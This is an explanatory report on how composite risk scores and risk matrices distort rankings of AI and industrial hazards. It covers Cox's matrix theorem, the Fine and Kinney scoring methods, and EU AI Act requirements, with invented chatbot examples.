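# Combining AI risk dimensions into one score: the distortions, and what safety-critical industries do instead

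## How severity, likelihood and exposure become one number

A risk assessment describes how much harm something could do and how probable that harm is. AI companies, the organisations that test their models and the trackers that log AI incidents often reduce this description to a single number, letter grade or colour, called a composite score in this report. A manager can use composite scores to quickly compare a biosecurity hazard with a privacy hazard and decide which to treat first. Safety staff in the US Navy were multiplying ratings of danger in 1971, before the practice was used in AI. How accurately a composite score reflects the underlying risks depends on the kind of scale used for the ratings and on the aggregation rule, which is the formula or table that combines them.

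### Severity, likelihood and exposure

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, such as recommending ten times the correct dose of a heart drug. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, from a night of nausea to death. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and it needs a unit, such as "per use" or "per year", to be meaningful. Exposure is how many people, uses or hours are subject to the hazard, which in this case is the number of medical questions users ask.

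Say that one medical answer in ten million leads to a serious injury, and that users ask 200 million medical questions a year. Likelihood per use times the number of uses gives events per year:

1/10,000,000 × 200,000,000 = 20 serious injuries a year

A second chatbot injures someone once in 100,000 answers but gives only 100,000 answers a year, so it is expected to cause one injury a year. It is a hundred times as dangerous per use as the first chatbot but does a twentieth of the damage per year. If the uses are independent, the probability of at least one injury in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the likelihood per use and n is the number of uses. That is about 63% for the second chatbot and almost 100% for the first. Because this yearly probability already depends on the number of uses, an assessor who rates likelihood per year and then multiplies by exposure counts exposure twice.

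Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, both in real units. If each injury means 30 days in hospital, the first chatbot causes about 600 hospital days a year. This single number also leaves out information, because one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same expected harm.

Anyone can check estimates in real units for errors that nobody could catch in a rating of "3". *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management* (Kinney and Wiruth, 1976), a report for the US Navy, gives 56,000 American car deaths a year and a rate of 45 per billion vehicle-miles, which together imply a believable 1.2 trillion miles of driving a year. It also gives 3,000 deaths a year from choking on steak and a risk of one death per 500 million steaks. Those two figures imply that Americans ate 1.5 trillion steaks a year, roughly 7,000 each, so at least one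 of them is wrong.

For many AI hazards, though, nobody knows the rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system, and that discrimination and other harms to rights are difficult to capture even with rough scales. Assessors who must still set priorities tend to use ratings instead.

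### What arithmetic a scale allows

A rating from 1 to 5 is usually ordinal, meaning that 4 is worse than 3 and 3 is worse than 2, but the scale doesn't show by how much. Assessors can sort such ratings or take the median or the highest, but they cannot safely average them. If two reviewers both rate the severity of hazard X at 3, and rate hazard Y at 1 and 4, X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5. If the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are then replaced with 1, 2, 5, 20, 100, which keep the same order, X averages 5 and Y averages 10.5. Y now ranks above X, although neither reviewer has changed their opinion.

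An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but a zero set by convention. Differences and averages are meaningful on it but ratios are not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as deaths, dollars or events per year, has equal steps and a true zero, which makes multiplication and division meaningful too. The chatbot calculation above works because every quantity in it is on a ratio scale.

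### Five rules applied to four hazards

The ratings that follow are invented and run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), with likelihood rated per use. A risk matrix assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity bands, and the assessor simply looks up the cell:

| Likelihood per use | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
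| 4 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 3 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 2 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

This table leaves out exposure unless the assessor includes it in a likelihood per year. The other four rules are formulas and can use all three ratings. The product is severity × likelihood × exposure and ranges from 1 to 125. The weighted average multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results; the weights here are 0.5 for severity and 0.25 each for likelihood and exposure. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it ranges from 1 to 5 and ranks hazards in the same order as the product. The maximum is the highest of the three ratings.

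| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood per use | Exposure | Matrix | Product | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medication advice | 4 | 3 | 4 | High | 48 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 4 |
| Help with making a pathogen | 5 | 1 | 2 | Medium | 10 | 3.25 | 2.15 | 5 |
| Disclosure of a home address | 3 | 3 | 3 | Medium | 27 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Rude reply | 1 | 4 | 5 | Low | 20 | 2.75 | 2.71 | 5 |

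Four of the rules rank medication advice first, but the rules agree on nothing else. Three distortions are already visible. Range compression gives very different risks the same or nearly the same score, as when the matrix rates both pathogen help and a disclosed address Medium. Rank reversal means that a score puts two items in the wrong order, or that their order flips when the labels, rule or comparison set changes. For example, pathogen help ranks above the disclosed address in the weighted average but below it in the product. Compensation means that a good result on one dimension cancels a bad result on another, so pathogen help has half the product of a rude reply despite having the worst possible severity.

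The rules also require different things of the ratings. A matrix needs only ordinal bands, because looking up a cell involves no arithmetic, but it can still suffer from range compression. An average requires equal steps between ratings, and a product or geometric mean requires a true zero. The maximum needs only an order, but that order must hold across dimensions, so that a 5 for exposure is as bad as a 5 for severity. Falsely treating the two as equivalent gives the rude reply the same score as the pathogen. The maximum makes more sense when all the ratings are of one kind, such as the severities of several harms from the same system.

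### Where the matrix and the products came from

The US Department of Defense developed the risk matrix in its system safety standard in stages, which McAllister and Turner trace in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. A 1966 military specification had neither risk levels nor a matrix. The first edition of the standard, in 1969, defined hazard levels but still had no matrix. The 1977 revision, *MIL-STD-882A*, added probabilities in words, and listed "hazard severity" and "hazard probability" separately under the heading of risk assessment. Later editions combined the two lists in a table. In 882E, a hazard gets a code such as 3D, meaning the third severity category and the fourth probability level. The table converts this code into a single level of High, Serious, Medium or Low, which no longer shows the two ratings separately.

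General risk management uses the same approach. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, covers both consequence–likelihood matrices and index methods, which combine ratings by formula. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. The risk matrix was one of three they "strongly recommended", because it lets a company compare risks and set priorities. They also advised companies to use several techniques together.

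In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part or process can fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the fault. The traditional risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, so it lies between 1 and 1,000. Detection takes the place of exposure in other formulas. Koessler and Schuett cite two groups of researchers who have adapted the analysis to AI. Some of the industries that relied on the risk priority number have since changed the method.

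Fine (1971) proposed multiplying probability, exposure and consequence in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, to solve a budget problem at the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory. Inspections found more hazards than the laboratory could correct at once, and he complained that the decision to pay for an expensive repair depended to a great extent on the "salesmanship" of the safety staff. A formula would at least assess every hazard by the same criteria, which is still the best practical argument for a composite score.

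Fine defined exposure as how often the triggering event occurs, and probability as the chance that the accident then follows. Fine's score multiplies both by consequences, as the chatbot calculation does. In real units the product would be expected harm, but Fine used ratings. An even chance gets a probability rating of 6 and a "one in a million" possibility gets 0.1, so a real ratio of 500,000 to 1 becomes 60 to 1.

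Fine's worked cases show the formula in use. Pedestrians at the laboratory shared a narrow road with cars leaving at the end of the day. A death rates 25 for consequences, an inattentive walker appears occasionally (3), and the rest of the accident sequence is very improbable (0.5), so the score is 25 × 3 × 0.5 = 37.5. In a machine shop, workers cleaned metal with compressed air while others nearby took off their safety glasses. A disabling eye injury rates 5, the lapse happens many times a day (10), and an injury is "quite possible" (6), so the score is 300. The eye injury gets eight times the priority of the death. A third case, a propane tank beside a sloping road, shows how much the score depends on the rater's judgment. Fine described the chain of events from a skidding truck to an explosion as almost "one in a million", which suggests a rating of 0.1 on his own table, but he entered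 0.5, raising the score from 2.5 to 12.5.

Fine wrote that the score of one case alone is "meaningless" and is useful only for comparison with other cases. Five years later, Kinney and Wiruth built on his report and tied each range of scores to an action. Above 400, managers should consider stopping the operation. From 200 to 400 the hazard needs immediate correction, from 70 to 200 correction, and from 20 to 70 attention. A risk that scores below 20 is perhaps acceptable. Kinney and Wiruth called the underlying values "arbitrarily chosen" but self-consistent, and said that experience supported the bands and might lead to changes in them.

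They also changed the scales, lowering a death from 25 to 15 and a disability from 5 to 3. Fine's pedestrian now scores 22.5 and his eye injury 180. The ratio between the two is still eight to one, which supports Fine's view of the scores as comparisons. But the change in scale affects what action is required. Under the 1976 bands, the eye injury's old score of 300 would require immediate correction, while its new score of 180 requires correction but not immediately. Their consequence factor follows the formula (damage/100)^0.4, with damage in dollars, so a tenfold rise in damage multiplies the factor by only about 2.5. Many later users encountered the method in this form, with arbitrary ratings and fixed thresholds for action.

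### What EU rules ask for

European law gives AI developers a reason to combine at least two of the dimensions. The EU AI Act, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition does not mention exposure, which enters only if the probability covers a period or a population. "Combination" does not have to mean multiplication, since a pair of ratings side by side would also satisfy the word. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, examines a tension between the Act's definition, which implies quantification, and its references to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative view.

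The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Its safety and security chapter covers what the Act calls the systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can present an estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution" or in another adequate format. The Code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage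 in euros.

These formats preserve very different amounts of information. A probability distribution gives the chance of each size of harm, so a reader can tell a frequent small loss from a rare catastrophe. A matrix entry keeps only a likelihood band and a severity band. A single label such as "moderate" doesn't show whether the harm was probable and mild or improbable and grave. However, the Code requires the report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office to include the relevant test results alongside the score, and to explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

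Measure 4.1 raises the problem of aggregation again, this time across risks instead of within one. Signatories must determine whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is, and they must describe their method, but the Code prescribes no formula. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly decide risk by risk and either don't combine the risks or do so only implicitly. Some established practice deliberately permits compensation. Under the principle "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept a worse risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It is an open question whether this should apply to frontier AI, and Ziosi and colleagues ask in particular whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Such a model can still pass under a weighted sum if its other risks are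 low enough, but it fails under a hard gate, which is a minimum condition that applies whatever the other results are.

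## What mathematics shows about risk matrices

A company that treats its High risks before its Medium ones relies on its risk matrix to order hazards correctly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes (range compression) and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one (rank reversal). It also shows that for some sets of hazards, using a matrix leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

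The proofs put probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst harm under consideration. Expected harm is probability times severity. Different hazards can have the same expected harm. For example, 0.2 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2 all equal 0.16. On a graph, these hazards lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard must be less probable to have the same expected harm. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curve cuts across them, and most of Cox's results follow from this mismatch.

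### Three conditions and the colours they force

The 2009 Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proofs. Cox's weakest condition, weak consistency, requires every hazard in a red cell to have more expected harm than every hazard in a green cell. It doesn't apply to yellow cells.

Even this requirement rules out many tables, because it means a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell and a red cell both cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 and meet at a severity of 0.6, with green on the lower-severity side. A hazard in the green cell with probability and severity both 0.59 has an expected harm of 0.35, while a hazard in the red cell with probability 0.41 and severity 0.61 has an expected harm of only 0.25.

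A red cell also cannot appear in the left column or the bottom row. Those cells extend to zero on one axis, so each contains some hazards with almost no expected harm, less than that of some hazards in the green cell in the bottom left corner. A matrix with green at the bottom left and red at the top right therefore needs at least three colours.

The next condition, betweenness, is that a small rise in probability and severity should not move a hazard from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour. No 2 by 2 matrix can satisfy it, because a diagonal line through the centre goes straight from the lowest cell to the highest.

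Consistent colouring requires equal risks to get the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this because curves of equal expected harm cross the cells, so Cox applied it only to red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The same rule applies in reverse to green cells. Yellow cells are those that lie between red and green or overlap with both.

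Cox proved that under all three conditions the left column and bottom row must be green, and that the second column and second row cannot contain red. For a three-colour matrix of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 cells, only one pattern remains. This is the 4 by 4 version with equal bands:

| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
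| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Expected harm is at most 0.25 in green cells and at least 0.25 in red ones. Yellow cells range from about 0.06 to 0.5, so they overlap with both. A 20% chance of the worst possible harm is green, which is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes. This follows from using equal bands, because the lowest row covers every probability from zero to 25%.

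The 5 by 5 matrix used earlier for the four chatbot hazards only partly meets these standards. If its bands are equal, every Low cell is at or below 0.16 and every High cell is at or above it, so the matrix is only just weakly consistent. But it has two Medium cells in its bottom row and a High cell in its second row, which the theorem forbids. Published matrices often do worse. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommend matrices as best practice, all of which broke at least one of Cox's rules.

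The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously. Commenting on the blog post, Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, objected that some systems have only two states, "we're OK" or "we're dead", so green and red cells can justifiably be adjacent. The blog's author agreed that the conclusions do not apply to such cases. Most AI harms can vary gradually in frequency and severity, so the conclusions apply to them.

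### How many pairs the colours can order

Cox's best-known figure is that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare fewer than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. The standard assumption about random selection, which Eight to Late spells out, is that probability and severity are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The true risk is their product. A comparison is unambiguous only if the ratings guarantee which hazard is riskier. It therefore fails if both hazards have the same rating, or if one is green and the other yellow and those colours cover overlapping ranges of risk.

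The share of random pairs that contain one green cell and one red cell depends on the table. In the permitted 3 by 3 pattern, five of the nine cells are green and one is red, so the share is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12%. For the 4 by 4 pattern, it is 2 × 7/16 × 4/16, or 22%. Cox gave "less than 10%" as an example for typical matrices, but well-coloured ones can exceed it.

The other 90% of comparisons are not necessarily wrong. In the 3 by 3 pattern, 43% of pairs get the same colour. Another 44% pair a yellow hazard with a green or red one, and the colours rank most of these correctly but don't guarantee the order.

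AI hazards are not uniformly distributed. A matrix with equal bands would put likelihoods of one in ten million and one in a hundred per use in the same bottom row, so it would produce many more ties than the calculation suggests. However, an assessor who only wants to separate the worst hazards from the trivial ones needs just the red–green comparisons, which are the ones a weakly consistent matrix gets right.

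### A rank reversal on a 5 by 5 matrix

Suppose that a 5 by 5 matrix has equal bands of 0.2 on both axes, and that the assessor scores each cell by multiplying its two band numbers. One hazard is moderate on both dimensions and the other is rare but severe:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152 |
| Rare and severe | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.050 |

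The rare hazard gets the higher score, despite having a third of the moderate hazard's expected harm, because the score reflects only the largest expected harm each cell can hold. A cell in probability band i and severity band j holds expected harms from 0.04 × (i − 1) × (j − 1) up to 0.04 × i × j, so its score, i × j, is proportional to the upper limit. The moderate hazard's cell runs from 0.04 to 0.16, and the rare hazard's from 0 to 0.20. If hazards are spread evenly within each cell, the average expected harm is 0.09 in both, so the difference between scores of 4 and 5 does not reflect a difference in average expected harm.

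These reversals come from the bands themselves, so they occur even when a matrix uses only colours. Changing the numbers attached to the bands can cause other reversals. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of only $11.25 million. A company that worked through the red cells before the yellow one would leave its largest expected loss until last. Eight of the 30 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed had matrices with this structure.

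### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox showed that a risk matrix can be wrong systematically, not just in isolated cases, when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less probable. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his example, in which a 2 by 2 matrix rates a hazard Low if it is low on both axes, High if it is high on both, and Medium otherwise.

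Let both axes split at 0.5, and let every hazard lie on the line probability = 0.75 − severity. The two values always add up to 0.75, so no hazard can reach 0.5 on both axes and none is High. A hazard is Low when its severity lies between 0.25 and 0.5, because its probability then lies between 0.25 and 0.5 as well. These are some of the hazards on the line:

| Severity | Probability | Expected harm | Rating |
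|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Expected harm is severity × (0.75 − severity). It rises from zero to a peak of 0.141 at a severity of 0.375, then falls to zero. At severities of 0.25 and 0.5, where the rating changes, it equals 0.125. Every Low hazard therefore has an expected harm above 0.125, and every Medium hazard has one at or below 0.125, so whenever the matrix gives two hazards different ratings, the one rated higher has the lower expected harm.

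If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third of them are rated Low and two thirds Medium. Two hazards picked at random then get different ratings 4/9 of the time, and the riskier hazard always gets the lower rating. The other 5/9 of the time, they tie. An assessor who breaks ties by tossing a coin therefore ranks 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for one who tosses a coin for every pair.

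This failure depends on where the hazards lie in relation to the matrix's boundaries, so negative correlation alone is not enough to produce it. If the line is probability = 1.2 − severity, the correlation is just as strong, but no hazard is low on both axes. Hazards in the middle of the line are now rated High, with expected harms between 0.35 and 0.36, and all the others are rated Medium, with expected harms of 0.35 or less. The same matrix now correctly orders every pair of hazards with different ratings.

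### Whether AI hazards follow the pattern

A typical list of AI hazards ranges from rude replies to help with making a pathogen. Few hazards are likely to be both frequent and severe. Vatanpour and colleagues note that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer. Similarly, an AI developer would withdraw or fix a product that often caused grave harm. Assessors also tend to leave out hazards that are both rare and trivial. Removing both kinds of hazard from a list produces a negative correlation between frequency and severity, even if none existed before.

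Such a list runs in roughly the same direction as Cox's line. It reproduces the complete reversal only if it also includes hazards in the middle, such as moderately harmful and moderately common medical errors, that have more expected harm than the hazards at either end but lower ratings. Whether real lists include such hazards is an empirical question.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether Cox's condition holds for infections from blood transfusions, using Canadian reports from 1987 to 1996. They plotted twelve infections and contaminants by frequency among blood donors, or in the whole population for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, and by a severity score they assigned, from 10 to 100,000. HIV was extremely rare and very severe, while the Epstein–Barr virus was very common and much milder. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which met the condition.

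The matrix nevertheless put its two categories in the right order. The Low infections had products of frequency and severity from 0.003 to 3, and the two Medium ones had 40 and 90. Misranking appeared only when the study added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated Medium with values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a Low virus had a fitted value of 10. The study therefore confirms that the reversal is possible with realistic numbers, but it found none in the recorded infections. The test was small, its severities rested on judgment, and the matrix had logarithmic bands, which limit the distortion.

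To repeat the test for AI, a developer would need three things for each hazard: a count of harmful events, the number of uses over which they were counted, and a severity in a unit common to all hazards, such as deaths or dollars. It could then divide the count by the number of uses to get a frequency, multiply that by severity, and count how many pairs of hazards the matrix puts in the wrong order. The correlation alone would not be enough, as the two lines above show.

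Rare hazards are the hardest to place on the graph. If a harm has never occurred in ten million independent uses, the 95% upper limit on its likelihood is about 3 in ten million per use. At that limit, a harm that would kill 20 million people would cause an expected six deaths per use. Usage data can therefore place rude replies precisely on the graph, but they provide almost no information about catastrophes, which have to be placed using models of how the harm would unfold or expert estimates.

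### Twenty deaths and twenty million

Many matrices have an open-ended top severity band, such as "more than ten deaths". An accident that kills 20 people then gets the same severity rating as one that kills 20 million. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year, they fall in the same cell, although the expected harm is 0.02 deaths a year for the first and 20,000 for the second. Thomas and colleagues found the same fault in a drilling matrix whose top band began at $20 million, so that a loss of that size was rated the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the 2010 Macondo blowout.

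Range compression can also cause a rank reversal. If the likelihood of the 20-death accident rises to one in a hundred per year and that of the 20-million-death accident falls to one in ten thousand, their expected harms are 0.2 and 2,000 deaths a year. Both accidents have the top severity rating, so only likelihood separates them. If their likelihoods fall in different bands, the smaller risk ranks higher.

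The likelihood axis can also have an open-ended band. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives Cox's example of fuel leaks rated under the military standard MIL-STD-882C. One system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent", so the rating depends on the severity of each leak, and the ten-pound leak is rated worse. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

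A yearly probability compresses AI harms in the same way. A chatbot that causes 20 serious injuries a year and one that causes 20,000 both have an almost 100% probability of seriously injuring someone in a given year. For recurring harms, the likelihood axis needs to show events per year.

### Which faults the repairs remove

The most useful fix is to make the top of each band the same multiple of its bottom, usually ten times, instead of giving every band the same width. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, showed that matrices with these logarithmic axes better distinguish hazards whose risks differ widely. Expected harm is frequency times severity, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and lines of equal expected harm become straight diagonals. The International Maritime Organization therefore calculates its risk index by adding the frequency index and the severity index,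 in a table that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces. Multiplying the indexes would be a mistake because it would give different scores to cells on the same diagonal. For example, indexes of 1 and 5 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but their products are 5 and 9.

Logarithmic axes reduce range compression but do not remove it. A cell that covers likelihoods from 0.001 to 0.01 per year and severities from 10 to 100 deaths includes expected harms from 0.01 to 1 death a year, a hundredfold range. Cells one diagonal higher run from 0.1 to 10, and cells two diagonals higher from 1 to 100. Two hazards whose indexes differ by two or more are therefore always ranked correctly, but those that differ by one can be reversed. For example, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.009 per year and a severity of 90 deaths has an expected harm of 0.81 deaths a year. One with a likelihood of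 0.011 and a severity of 11 deaths has an expected harm of only 0.12, but its index is one point higher.

With tenfold bands, a matrix can still rank one hazard below another that has less expected harm, but the difference is at most tenfold. Equal bands that start at zero have no such limit, because any cell in the bottom row can hold a hazard with almost no expected harm. Even with tenfold bands, a list of hazards could fall in the overlap between neighbouring diagonals and be ranked mostly in reverse order. Levine, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, calls matrices for negatively correlated hazards "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

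Logarithmic axes can also remove one of the restrictions in Cox's theorem. Eight to Late argues that the theorem would still apply, since anyone could redraw the table on linear axes. This is true of the rule that red cannot touch green, because lines of equal expected harm still slope downwards. But the rule against red in the bottom row depends on cells that reach zero. If the lowest likelihood band starts at one in a million per year, a cell for at least ten million deaths always has an expected harm of ten or more deaths a year, so it can be red without inconsistency. The rule still applies if the band is defined as "less than one in a million", because that band reaches zero.

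The limit on errors also disappears if the top severity band has no upper bound. Covering everything from a single death to the death of everyone on Earth would take ten columns if each band spanned a factor of ten, while the UK Ministry of Defence describes three to eight bands as typical. Wider bands would reduce the number of columns, but each cell would then cover a larger range.

Adding cells to a linear matrix helps less. If the 5 by 5 matrix becomes 10 by 10, the reversal in the earlier table disappears, since the moderate hazard now scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the rare one 1 × 10 = 10. But other reversals appear. A hazard with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.95 scores 1 × 10 = 10, with an expected harm of about 0.01, while a hazard with a probability and severity of 0.29 scores 3 × 3 = 9, with an expected harm of about 0.08. Smaller cells reduce the absolute differences within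 each cell, but the bottom row still reaches zero. Assessors also need more precise estimates, which do not exist for many AI harms.

Moving the boundaries can work very well when the assessor already knows where the hazards lie. In the worse-than-random example, shifting both splits from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the hazards in the middle of the line from Low to High, which puts every pair with different ratings in the right order. But if better safeguards later move the hazards to the line probability = 0.4 − severity, the middle hazards become Low again while the others remain Medium, and every pair with different ratings is again in the wrong order. Primatech, a process safety firm, advises users to identify the risk model behind a matrix and map the severity and likelihood levels to it carefully. This prevents some errors, but the matrix's rectangular cells still cannot follow the curves of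 equal risk.

A different fault arises when one hazard can have several outcomes. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example from weather forecasting in which a probability below 10% counts as unlikely. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. It produces no warning because each probability is too low on its own, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Another forecast gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and it produces a yellow warning.

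Their solution is to nest the severity bands, so that the columns mean "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each column, and the highest resulting level becomes the warning. An AI evaluator could do the same for bad medical advice, with separate probabilities for any injury, permanent injury or worse, and death. The rating then never falls when a severe outcome becomes more likely.

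Nesting combines the outcomes of one hazard, but analysts must still decide what counts as one hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides a safety issue into several accidents that each appear less risky. Suppose fraud with an AI model's help has a likelihood of 0.03 per year, which falls in the band from 0.01 to 0.1. If an analyst splits it into four equally likely kinds of fraud, each has a likelihood of about 0.0075 per year and falls in the next band down.

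Even with these repairs, a company cannot decide from a risk matrix how to spend its safety budget. Suppose a High risk causes ten expected deaths a year and $10 million would prevent one of them, while a Medium risk causes four and $1 million would prevent them all. The first $1 million is better spent on the Medium risk. Cox concluded that a matrix's categories cannot guide the allocation of resources effectively. More accurate categories would not change this, because the matrix contains neither the cost of a safety measure nor its effect.

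### Whether expected harm is the right yardstick

All these errors are judged by expected harm, a standard some people reject for catastrophes. A society may have good reasons to treat a rare disaster as worse than a steady series of single deaths with the same expected harm. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that probability and outcome alone never determine a risk. An assessment also needs the decision maker's preferences, meaning how strongly that person wants to avoid each loss.

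Wall illustrates this with a simulated forecast of earthquake costs over 20 years. The forecast implies a significant risk for someone who regards costs above 20 as a loss, but not for someone who sets that threshold above about 27.8. For losses beyond the threshold, Wall uses a formula from psychology that raises the size of the loss to a power of 0.7, so a loss a million times as large weighs only about 16,000 times as much. The formula describes how people tend to react to losses and is a poor guide to how much a million deaths should matter. Someone especially concerned about catastrophes would choose a power above 1.

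That choice can change which ranking is wrong. In the 5 by 5 example, the moderate hazard had three times the expected harm of the rare, severe one. Raising severity to a power above about 2.2 before multiplying it by probability makes the rare hazard the larger risk, so the matrix's ranking of the two is correct. In the worse-than-random example, squaring severity is enough to make the matrix's ranking correct for some of the Low and Medium pairs.

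This defence of the matrix works only if its designer chose the colours to express such a preference and said so. Otherwise the agreement is accidental, and the same table will make errors elsewhere. Some faults remain however much weight severity receives. Under any continuous measure of risk that rises with both probability and severity, lines of equal risk slope downwards, so they cut across the matrix's rectangular cells. And if more deaths are worse than fewer, a severity band that includes both 20 and 20 million deaths hides an important difference. This omission is more serious for anyone concerned about catastrophes, because catastrophes fall in that open-ended band.

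## What happens when scores are multiplied or averaged

A formula can combine more ratings than a risk matrix can, and it gives finer results than the matrix's few colours. But its ranking can depend on choices unrelated to the hazards, such as how the assessor numbers the ratings or which other systems are in the comparison.

### How labels change the order

Hazard A has a severity of 5 and a likelihood per use of 2. Hazard B has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Three ways of numbering the same ratings give these products:

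| Numbering | Hazard A | Hazard B | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 on both scales | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 | B |
| Severity relabelled 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |
| Both scales reversed, so that 1 is worst | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | A, because low is worse |

Krisper gives all three sets of labels as examples of how assessors number a five-level scale. Each set keeps the levels in the same order, which is the only information an ordinal scale contains.

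The product puts A first when the ratio between the two severity labels is larger than the ratio between the two likelihood labels. In the first row, the severity ratio is 5/3, about 1.7, and the likelihood ratio is 4/2, or 2, so B ranks first. In the second row, the severity ratio rises to 16/4, or 4, and A ranks first. Whenever one hazard is more severe and the other more likely, an assessor can choose labels that put either one first. A hazard that is worse on both ratings ranks first under any positive labels in the right order, but that pair can be ranked without a formula.

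Correct labels would match the real ratios of harm and likelihood. If a severity of 5 means 100 times as much harm as a severity of 3, and a likelihood of 4 is ten times as high as a likelihood of 2, then A (severity 5, likelihood 2) has ten times the expected harm of B (severity 3, likelihood 4).

The reversal in the third row has a different cause. Both hazards' ratings add up to 7, and when two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair whose numbers are closer together has the larger product. The moderate hazard, B, therefore has the larger product whichever way the scale runs, so it ranks as the greater risk when high numbers are bad and the smaller risk when low numbers are bad.

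Of the 30 oil and gas papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 25 used ascending scores and five used descending ones. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a magazine summary of their study, describes how they chose the papers. They searched an industry database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They removed 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one, and then dropped those that repeated an example. The sample includes only published papers that recommend matrices, so it can't show how often the choice of numbering led companies to rank real hazards wrongly.

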